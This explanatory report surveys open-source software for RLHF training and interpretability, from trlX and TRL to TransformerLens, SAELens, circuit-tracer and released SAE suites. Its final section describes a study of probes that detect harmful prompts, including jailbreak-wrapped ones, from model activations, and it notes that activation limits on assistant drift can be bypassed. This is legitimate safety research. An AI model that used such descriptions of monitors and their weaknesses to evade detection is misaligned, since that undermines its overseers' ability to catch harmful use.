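CarperAI started trlX in October 2022, crediting TRL as its inspiration, and aimed at larger models. The standard version handled models of up to 20 billion parameters, and a second version used NVIDIA's software to handle larger ones. In a paper on trlX, Havrilla and colleagues described training models of 70 billion parameters and more. The project attracted 4,592 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. But ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded no code pushed to it after 8 January 2024, a month after the paper came out at a leading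 conference. When the site last checked, in March 2025, 98 issues were open.

CarperAI's project page has no notice that development has stopped and no explanation of why. The developers may have moved to other jobs or lost their funding.

A more visible problem is that trlX covered only two methods, PPO and implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). ILQL learns from a fixed set of scored answers, so the model doesn't have to write new ones during training. Havrilla and colleagues found it competitive with PPO and easier to run. People did want something simpler than PPO, but most chose DPO. Hugging Face published a guide to DPO in TRL in August 2023, five months before the last recorded push to trlX, and GRPO appeared a month after that push. The lack of newer methods would have driven users away, but it may be as much a result of the developers leaving as a reason for the project's decline.

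TRL kept adding methods and had more than 75 by version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026. In the announcement, Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the developers say they designed the library for a field that keeps replacing its methods, where any assumption about which parts are essential soon goes out of date. Reward models, for instance, were central to PPO, unnecessary for DPO, and then returned as automatic checks that may not be models at all.

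TRL's developers handle new training methods mainly by keeping stable and experimental trainers in the same package. They promise not to make changes to the stable trainers that break users' programs without a new major version number, while the experimental ones can change at any time. A method moves to the stable side if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. The developers say that refusing immature methods would make TRL irrelevant within months, but that promising to support them all would cause constant breakages.

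TRL's developers also copy code on purpose. Programmers normally keep code that several methods share in one place, but a change there can break all of those methods, so the developers often give each method its own copy. Large parts of the GRPO trainer match the trainer for RLOO, a similar method, almost line for line. The developers admit it was a mistake to write a common interface early on for "judges", the programs that evaluate a model's answers, because hardly anyone used it.

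Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, run on top of TRL, so renaming a single setting in TRL could break both. This gave TRL's developers at Hugging Face another reason to be careful. They say they never decided to turn their research code into a library, but found that people were already treating it as one.

This account is plausible, but it comes from the developers of a successful project looking back, and nobody has tested whether copied code is why the project lasted. TRL also had the backing of a company whose main business is hosting the models and datasets that TRL's users download. That probably helped it survive, although OpenRLHF has lasted without dedicated funding.

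### OpenRLHF and verl

OpenRLHF, first released in July 2023, is closer to what trlX was meant to be. Its developers wanted to train large models quickly without the complexity of industrial systems, so they built it from existing tools: Ray to coordinate the machines, vLLM to generate answers and DeepSpeed to do the training. Hu and colleagues count 8,523 lines of code in its core, compared with 19,071 for TRL and 32,325 for verl. However, an update to Ray, vLLM or DeepSpeed can break OpenRLHF.

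Hu and colleagues also measured OpenRLHF's speed. Using GRPO on a set of school maths problems, OpenRLHF finished one pass through the data in 1,657 seconds, while TRL took 5,189, about three times as long. In a PPO test on 1,024 prompts, OpenRLHF was 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, another early library. Hu and colleagues report average speedups over verl of 1.22 to 1.68 times, depending on model size, but averaging the step times in the same table by the paper's method gives only 1.15 to 1.39. OpenRLHF was still faster in every setting they tried, but its developers ran these tests themselves, against version 0.4 of verl, which has since reached 0.9.

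The paper lists Google, NVIDIA, Tencent and Baidu among OpenRLHF's adopters, and Carnegie Mellon University used it to teach a language-processing course in 2025. It's hard to know how much weight to give such lists. This one also includes ByteDance, even though ByteDance makes verl, so a company's name may only mean that one team there used the library.

ByteDance released verl in late 2024 as the open version of a system whose research paper describes it as an RLHF framework. Most of the dozens of projects listed on verl's page now focus on areas other than RLHF, such as mathematical reasoning, web search, coding or controlling a computer. The library supports reward models and automatic checks, and works with models of up to 671 billion parameters. ByteDance has used it to train its own reasoning models, and the page also lists Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi,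 among verl's adopters and contributors.

A library can also stay useful through later libraries that borrow its design or code, even if few people install it directly. Verl's developers credit OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed-Chat as inspirations for its design. Griggs and Moritz found that several newer libraries had taken their training code from TRL and that many others ran verl's.

### How many people use these libraries

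When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0, it compared TRL with its competitors. The download counts here come from PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Time since last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Same day |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months |
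| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day |

Which library is most popular depends on the figure used. LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many stars as TRL but less than a hundredth of its downloads. Torchtune, a fine-tuning library, still had over 370,000 downloads a month although its developers hadn't released a new version for 11 months, so a high download count doesn't prove that a project is being actively developed.

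Many downloads are automatic. Some organisations keep complete copies of PyPI, and according to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download counts, these mirrors fetch every new release. Software companies also run tests that reinstall packages each time a programmer changes code. TRL's count probably includes many of these downloads, as well as installations by people who wanted Unsloth or Axolotl and may not know they are using TRL.

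Downloads can also understate use. PyPI doesn't count copies taken directly from GitHub, and many of verl's published training recipes include instructions to install an exact version from there. TRL had over 800 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF, but is very unlikely to have had 800 times as many users.

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much those companies rely on open libraries. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. This shows high demand for the work these libraries do, but companies spending that much can afford to write their own software. Lambert also warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for outsiders, which could leave open libraries mainly to smaller developers, universities and students.

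### What is left of RLHF in the software

Hugging Face still develops TRL quickly. In *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, Dirhoussi (2026) used version 1.14 in September to run generation and training on separate machines. Hugging Face's August documentation, *TRL*, shows which methods the developers now promise to support.

| Trainer | What the model learns from | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
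| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Stable |
| Reward model | Preference pairs | Stable |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Stable |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Stable |
| GRPO and RLOO | Scores for its own new answers | Stable |
| Distillation | A teacher model's predictions | Stable |
| PPO | Scores for its own new answers, with a critic | Experimental |
| Online DPO, Nash-MD and XPO | Preferences between new answers | Experimental |
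| ORPO and CPO | Preference pairs | Experimental |

TRL still supports reward models and DPO well, and its introductory examples for both use UltraFeedback. PPO, TRL's original method, is now less well supported. TRL's developers removed the first PPO trainer in version 0.12 and gave its name to a rewritten one. In version 0.26 they moved the new trainer, along with those for ORPO, CPO and several other methods, to the experimental section, where code may change or be deleted without notice.

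TRL users can still do RLHF without PPO by using GRPO to train on scores from a reward model. Those who want PPO, the original method, can use verl or OpenRLHF. OpenRLHF's current documentation, *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, still describes how to place all four of PPO's networks on shared GPUs.

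## Software for reading and changing a model's internals

Interpretability researchers mostly study a model's activations, which exist only while it is running, rather than changing its weights as TRL and its competitors do. Ordinary software for running models returns the answer and discards the activations. Since 2022, open-source libraries have made it easy to save activations or change them partway through a run. The best known, TransformerLens, is older than the SAE boom, and most of what it does is unrelated to SAEs.

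### A small experiment with hooks

A hook is a named point in a model where software can read or change an activation during a run. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook normally passes the activation on unchanged, so adding hooks doesn't alter the model's answers. A researcher can attach a function to any hook to copy the activation, set part of it to zero or replace it.

An experiment in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on two prompts. In both, John and Mary go to the store, one gives the other a bottle of milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. In the clean prompt, Mary gives the milk, so the natural next word is "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives it, so the next word should be "Mary".

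The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves all the activations. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researcher subtracts Mary's logit from John's. On the clean prompt the difference is 4.28, which makes "John" about 72 times (e^4.28) as likely as "Mary". On the corrupted prompt it is −2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John".

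Now the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, with a hook that replaces one activation with the one saved from the clean run. This is called activation patching. The result is the share of the clean answer that the patch recovers:

recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a difference between the two logits. A patch scores 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. If a patch raises the difference from −2.74 to 0.77, it scores 0.5.

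The notebook does this for each of the 17 tokens at the start of each of the 12 layers, which takes 204 runs. In the early layers, only the patch at the second mention of a name matters, and this is the one token that differs between the prompts. In the later layers, that patch stops working and a patch at the final token works instead. So around layers 7 and 8, the model moves the information to the final token, where it predicts the next word. It does this with attention heads, which copy information from one token to another.

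Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already studied this task in much more detail and identified 26 attention heads that carry it out. Roughly speaking, according to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, the heads find the names in the sentence, detect which one is repeated and predict the other. Patching alone shows where the information is but not how the model uses it, and one pair of prompts may be unrepresentative.

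*How to Think About Activation Patching* points out that the direction of the patch also matters. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. In the John and Mary example, the two tests are nearly equivalent because the model solves both prompts the same way.

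Researchers can do all this with PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, but its built-in hooks act only on the input or output of a whole component. TransformerLens adds hooks inside components, so a researcher can change a single attention head. In another example from the notebook, switching off one head in the first layer raises the model's average prediction error on a sentence from 4.00 to 5.45. The library also removes temporary hooks after each run, since a forgotten hook would keep changing the model in later experiments, perhaps unnoticed.

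### TransformerLens before and after the boom

Neel Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. Good open software existed for training and running models, but very little for investigating their internals. Nanda modelled the library on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, and wanted people outside large companies to be able to try an idea and see the result within moments.

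Most of the research featured on TransformerLens's project page dates from the first half of 2023, before the SAE papers of that autumn. It includes finding circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) and training linear probes. TransformerLens therefore predates the SAE boom, which extended it. In spring 2024 contributors added a way to insert SAEs into a model, and the maintainers almost immediately removed it in favour of SAELens, a separate library.

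Keeping TransformerLens up to date with new models was a bigger problem. Versions 1 and 2 loaded a model's weights into a single general-purpose transformer, written by Nanda and later contributors, instead of running the developer's own code. This transformer had the same hooks in the same places for every model, so an experiment written for GPT-2 could run on Llama with hardly any changes. But somebody had to work out how each new architecture differed from the others and add those differences to the library. Any mistake could make the TransformerLens version behave differently from the real model.

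Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as maintainer of TransformerLens in April 2024. In the first month, Meyer and about 20 contributors merged around 30 proposed changes, many of which had been waiting a long time. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer called supporting a wide range of models a very hard problem. One option was a general wrapper around models from Hugging Face, whose software includes standard versions of most open models. Meyer thought none of the options under discussion was likely to be the final answer.

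Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced version 3 of the library on 17 April 2026, after more than a year of work. The new version is a wrapper that runs Hugging Face's own implementation of a model and adds hooks through an adapter, a piece of code that identifies which parts of the model are the attention heads, the layers and so on. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of reimplementing the model. Version 2 launched with about two dozen model families, while version 3 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

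The second figure is less impressive than it looks, since thousands of models on Hugging Face are variants of the same few architectures. The maintainers publish a table of the ones they have tested end to end. Support for Mamba, a type of model that doesn't use attention, was rough at launch, and the new loader had no setting for splitting a model across several GPUs.

Earlier versions simplified a model's weights as they loaded them, which left its predictions the same but changed its activations. Version 3 keeps the original weights by default, so a researcher who repeats a 2023 experiment without turning the simplification back on may get different numbers from the same model. Old hook names still work, but the maintainers may remove them in version 4.

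Some tools still use the old loader. One is NeuronScope, a small program that ranks the parts of a model that affect its answer. It installs version 3.6, but the old loader limits it to 249 models and alternative names for them.

### Who keeps it running

Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer had introduced Larson, a former colleague, to the library. Meyer had got the role in a similar way, after a conversation with Joseph Bloom, a co-author of SAELens.

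Both handovers worked, but they depended on one person knowing another who was willing and able to do the job. If nobody had been found, TransformerLens might have been left unmaintained, as trlX was, and many more people would have been affected. In a comment on *TransformerLens Bridge funding*, a 2025 appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR.

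This work also costs little. In the appeal, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months' work on the adapters, plus $3,000 for a junior contributor. Meyer's work on the library for the rest of 2025 would have been covered by $30,000. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the first two months, and later donations covered the year. The $30,000 is a small fraction of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the price of one modest contract for preference data. Neither figure includes volunteers' unpaid work, and the library might have needed much more money if Meyer had charged a typical engineer's salary.

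Larson is trying to reduce the expert work involved with a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapter for a new architecture. An automatic test then compares the adapted model's outputs with those of the Hugging Face original, which should make mistakes in the draft easy to catch. If this works well, TransformerLens will depend less on any one person's knowledge of its code, though someone will still have to decide what to accept and fix what breaks.

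### nnsight and larger models

The nnsight library, built by a team based at Northeastern University, had avoided the reimplementation problem from the start because it works on the original PyTorch model. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code specifying which activations to read or change, and nnsight records those instructions as a graph, then inserts them into the model's own computation. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), three lines of code set three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

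The instructions are separate from the model, so a researcher can send them to another computer. The same team runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs and runs experiments for many people at once. A user adds one setting to the code, and NDIF runs the experiment and returns only the requested results.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built this service because interpretability researchers were still studying small models long after better ones became available. They examined 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25%. Larger models are hard to study partly because they need so much hardware. Just loading a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

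TransformerLens is still more convenient for comparing models, because its hooks have the same names in all of them. With nnsight, researchers have to learn what each developer called the parts of a model, or use nnterp, a separate library that standardises the names. Version 3 of TransformerLens has narrowed the difference by adopting nnsight's basic approach of leaving the original model in place.

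### SAELens and tests with known answers

SAELens does for SAEs roughly what TRL does for preference training. It includes code for training several kinds of SAE. Users can also download other people's trained SAEs by name, and upload their own to Hugging Face for others to load in the same way. Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin are its named authors. Chanin now leads its development at Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model features.

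SAELens version 6, the current series, changed how users train and load sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to the project, the SAEs work on any activation of the right size, whether it comes from TransformerLens, nnsight or plain PyTorch, so an SAE trained with SAELens would still be usable if TransformerLens disappeared.

SAE developers have trouble measuring progress. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents, so developers rely on indirect tests, such as whether another model can describe the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, report that scores on the standard set of these tests vary so much between training runs that small improvements are hard to detect.

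To test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against a known right answer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from concepts they had chosen themselves. Their benchmark, now part of SAELens, represents these concepts as 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. For each activation, a program chooses which directions are active, gives each one a strength and adds them up, as an SAE's decoder does. About 34 directions are active at a time, and some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "animal". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real model probably also has too few latents for all the model's concepts.

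The main score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the direction it matches best. It combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the direction's appearances that the latent catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. A separate score measures how closely the latents' directions line up with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. SAELens' *SynthSAEBench* gives these results for SAEs with an average of 25 active latents:

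| Type of SAE | How it keeps the code sparse | F1 | Match with true directions | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalty on the total size of the code | 0.56 | 0.60 | 77% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | Drops latents below a learned threshold | 0.73 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first latents must also work alone | 0.88 | 0.79 | 78% |
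| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time | 0.45 | 0.69 | 84% |

The matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (SAE) had the lowest reconstruction error but the worst latents. A developer who looked only at reconstruction error, the easiest thing to measure on a real model, would have chosen it. The standard type, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, also did badly, so some early SAEs may have been worse than the method could produce.

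A simple probe trained on the true labels reached an F1 score of 0.97, well above any of these SAEs. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes an experiment aimed at closing that gap. Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the F1 score and left it to work overnight, with each training run taking about 20 minutes. By morning the score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it matched the probe's 0.97. Claude's most original contribution was to find a 2010 dictionary-learning paper and turn its algorithm, which refines the code over several steps, into a new SAE encoder.

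These gains may not carry over to real models. Chanin's first attempts to use the new encoder on language models gave mixed results, and one setting that worked on the benchmark failed completely. Testing a single change properly can cost over $1,000 in computing. Commenters on the post warned that an AI system trying many ideas against one score will find some that work only by chance, and Chanin agreed that this had probably happened to some extent. Claude also made ordinary mistakes, once declaring that an idea had failed when a bug had kept its code from testing it.

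The benchmark also assumes that models store concepts as directions in superposition, which is now disputed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test. An SAE that fails when the assumption is true by design is unlikely to succeed on a real model, but one that passes may still fail on a real one. So far the benchmark's users seem to be mostly people building better SAEs, so it seems less likely to last than the parts of SAELens that let other researchers download and use SAEs.

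### How circuit-tracer came together

SAELens can show which latents are active, but not how one leads to another. Anthropic researchers developed a method for this, and *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, applied it to an 18-layer model. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer, a public version for open models.

The method uses transcoders, sparse networks that imitate part of a model. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents from a long list, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activation it was given.

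Circuit-tracer runs the model on a prompt and substitutes transcoders for its MLPs. It holds the attention patterns and a few other parts of the calculation at their values from that run. With those fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the transcoders' errors, and the library can calculate each contribution exactly. If a latent for Texas received an input of 6, for instance, 4 might come from a latent for Dallas, 1 from a latent for states and 1 from the errors, which the library tracks separately. The result is a graph connecting the prompt to the predicted next word. Most connections are weak, so users remove the weak ones before trying to interpret the rest.

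Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested their library, *circuit-tracer*, on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, by asking the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The library's graph included latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", as Anthropic had found in its own models. They then reversed the Texas latents and strongly activated latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards the answer, although they had to activate the California latents at ten times their usual strength.

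Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two junior researchers, were able to lead circuit-tracer because very little of it was new. They wrote it as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which pairs outside researchers with mentors at the company. They used TransformerLens to access the models, and their first graphs of Gemma used transcoders from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse networks that Google DeepMind had released in 2024. Neuronpedia hosts the interface where people can make graphs without writing code. Hanna and colleagues decided not to write software for training transcoders because several libraries already did that and the training is expensive.

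Other people have kept extending circuit-tracer, and Decode Research's *Releases* lists the changes in each version. In January 2026 it gained the option of using nnsight in place of TransformerLens, and support for transcoders from the second Gemma Scope release. It became an official Decode Research project in February. In April it added support for a type of transcoder that Meta researchers had trained for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have also worked together to repeat and extend the original research.

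circuit-tracer can run almost any open language model through nnsight, but it can't trace a model until someone has trained a transcoder for every MLP. It doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and it may miss the important mechanism when much of the graph comes from transcoder errors. Software bugs can also affect findings. Version 0.3.1 fixed one that had exaggerated the errors in graphs of some Llama and Gemma models, so anyone who had drawn conclusions from those graphs needed to regenerate them.

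### What would remain without SAEs

If researchers stopped using SAEs and transcoders tomorrow, they would lose some of this software and keep the rest.

| Use | Needs SAEs or transcoders? | Main software |
|---|---|---|
| Saving activations, patching, switching off components | No | TransformerLens, nnsight |
| Linear probes | No | TransformerLens or nnsight to collect activations |
| Steering with the difference between two averages | No | TransformerLens, nnsight |
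| Steering with a latent | Yes | SAELens, circuit-tracer |
| Searching a trained list of latents for unexpected concepts | Yes | SAELens |
| Tracing how latents affect one another | Yes | circuit-tracer |
| Comparing designs of SAE | Yes | SAELens |

Simpler methods have often matched or beaten SAEs at probing and steering, so researchers would lose least by dropping SAEs for those uses. In its own steering tests, Anthropic found that moderate changes to latents could shift a model's behaviour without harming its other abilities, but stronger changes could make the model unusable. The texts that activated a latent didn't always predict what steering with it would do.

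Neuronpedia and Anthropic now offer Assistant Axis, a demonstration of steering that needs no SAE. It measures how far a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has drifted from its usual assistant persona, and limits the relevant activations to keep it from drifting further. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, say that the model gives fewer harmful and flattering answers with these limits, though they can be bypassed. According to the same post, Neuronpedia, a site built for browsing SAE latents, now uses nnsight to run several of its models.

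Circuit-tracer would be the greatest loss, but it might survive in another form. Hanna and colleagues suggest adding an option to trace ordinary MLP neurons whose activity exceeds some threshold. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Tigges and colleagues found, researchers could use much of the same software to trace circuits in a new model without waiting for transcoders to be trained.

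## Released dictionaries of model features

A dictionary suite is a released set of SAEs or transcoders covering many layers of one model family. Suites provide the transcoders that circuit-tracer needs before it can trace a model, and they let SAELens users download SAEs, which most prefer to training their own. Google DeepMind published the first large suite in 2024 and a much larger one in December 2025, several months after its interpretability team decided to put less effort into SAE research.

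### What a suite contains

Each SAE in a suite is trained at one place in one model. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. At each place, users can choose among several SAEs that differ in how many latents they have and how many are active at once.

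*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the sparser of two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer of a small model was less accurate. With 38 active latents on average, it left 22.6% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 18.6% for the SAE with 76. A larger SAE, with more latents in total, often splits a broad concept from a smaller SAE into several narrower ones.

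Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card on Hugging Face shows how to load one of these SAEs by name with SAELens. For most purposes, it recommends SAEs with about 65,000 or 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active at a time. The weights come without descriptions of what the latents mean. Neuronpedia generates those separately, and according to its *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration page, they were due in late January 2026, about five weeks after the weights came out.

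Both of Google DeepMind's suites use a design called JumpReLU. The encoder computes a number z for each latent, as in any SAE, and then compares it with a threshold θ that the SAE has learned for that latent:

f = z if z is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise

If θ is 2, a latent is off when z is 1.5 but on when z is 3.2, where it keeps its full value. The original design sets only negative results to zero, so it would have kept the 1.5 too. The number of active latents can vary from token to token, whereas some other designs always keep the same number active.

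The loss also changes:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The original penalty was proportional to the sum of the latents' values, so training could lower it by shrinking every latent, including the important ones. The newer penalty depends only on how many latents are active. If two latents are active with values of 10 and 2, the original penalty is 12λ and the newer one is 2λ. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the count unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use an approximation.

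### Why sharing saves work

An SAE's encoder and decoder each have one weight for every combination of a latent and an entry in the activation, so the total is about twice the number of latents times the number of entries. In Gemma 3 27B, Google's largest Gemma 3 model, each activation has 5,376 entries. An SAE with 262,144 latents therefore has about 2.8 billion weights (2 × 262,144 × 5,376), more than the 2.6 billion in the smallest Gemma 2 model.

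A well-equipped laboratory can still train a single SAE. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with about 131,000 latents, using eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on the 8 billion activations they used for an SAE of this size takes about a day.

Building a suite means training many sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and it also requires running the language model on billions of tokens and saving its activations. For a single place in Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the model again, so they saved the activations and reused them for each new SAE. A university group that wanted its own SAEs would have to repeat all of this work or limit itself to one layer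 of a small model.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B model. It has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. Making it took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. The CC-BY-4.0 licence allows anyone to use the weights commercially if they credit the source.

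Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for the release, describes several additions. Every layer now has transcoders as well as SAEs, so researchers can trace circuits through any of the ten models. Each model also has a crosscoder for four of its layers, used to find concepts spread across several layers. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, in which the first latents on the list must also work without the rest. Training also penalizes latents that are active too often,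 since these tend to be hard to interpret. With a strong penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.

McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions by training the base models' SAEs a little longer on conversations. Some of the prompts came from OpenAssistant, and the Gemma models generated new answers, so the largest product of the SAE boom relied partly on a dataset from the RLHF boom.

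### Suites for Llama and Qwen

Other groups have made suites for other open models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) covered every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 256 SAEs, and said they aimed partly to reduce redundant training. Goodfire covered only one layer of a larger model. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes SAEs the company was already using in Ember, its commercial interpretability product.

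| Suite | Date | Maker | Models | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All, but only three in the 27B model |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Fudan University and others | Llama 3.1 8B | All |
| Goodfire's SAEs | January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One in each |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All |
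| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Another Alibaba team | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All, but only the first nine in the 8B model |

Until 2026, researchers who wanted to study Qwen models often had to train SAEs themselves. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training them for two small Qwen3 models with a public library's default settings, changing only the choice of layers for each model. Training SAEs this way is quick, but nobody else checks or reuses them.

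The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) filled much of this gap. It provides two sparse autoencoders for each of 64 layers in Qwen3.5-27B. These have about 107 billion weights in total, about four times as many as the model, and the whole suite has about 250 billion.

The Qwen team also tried the SAEs on model developers' practical problems. In one case, a model answering in English switched to Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activity, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which stopped the switching. In another, the team used latents for repetition to make a model produce endless loops, which it rarely produces on its own, then included those answers in reinforcement learning as examples of what to avoid. The team's main job is building models, but it also made the suite whose uses it was reporting.

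A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described another suite from Alibaba, this one for chat models. It overlaps less with Qwen-Scope than the names suggest, because six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models. The team trained the new suite on 14 NVIDIA GPUs and promised to release the weights in the coming months.

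### Detecting harmful prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs could compete with ordinary methods on a task that was not itself about interpretability. The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose.

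Researchers expected probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to do well when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry in the activation, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do this. If those latents represented concepts like danger or violence, the probe should still work on unfamiliar prompts.

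The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful prompts. They also put some dangerous-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words. A good detector had to flag harmful requests even when the jailbreak worked, without flagging harmless requests that contained alarming language.

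The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 prompts. They came from different collections and included jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones.

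The SAE probes did worse. No single latent could properly separate even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 latents classified the training prompts and similar new ones well, but it was less accurate on the out-of-distribution prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model may have performed worse than the linear probe because they had not been trained on real conversations. They were trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on conversations, and also trained the existing ones a little longer on conversations. Both helped about equally, but the longer training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

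They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which uses all the latents at once. Its out-of-distribution AUROC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE. So part of the problem is that the SAE loses information the detector needs.

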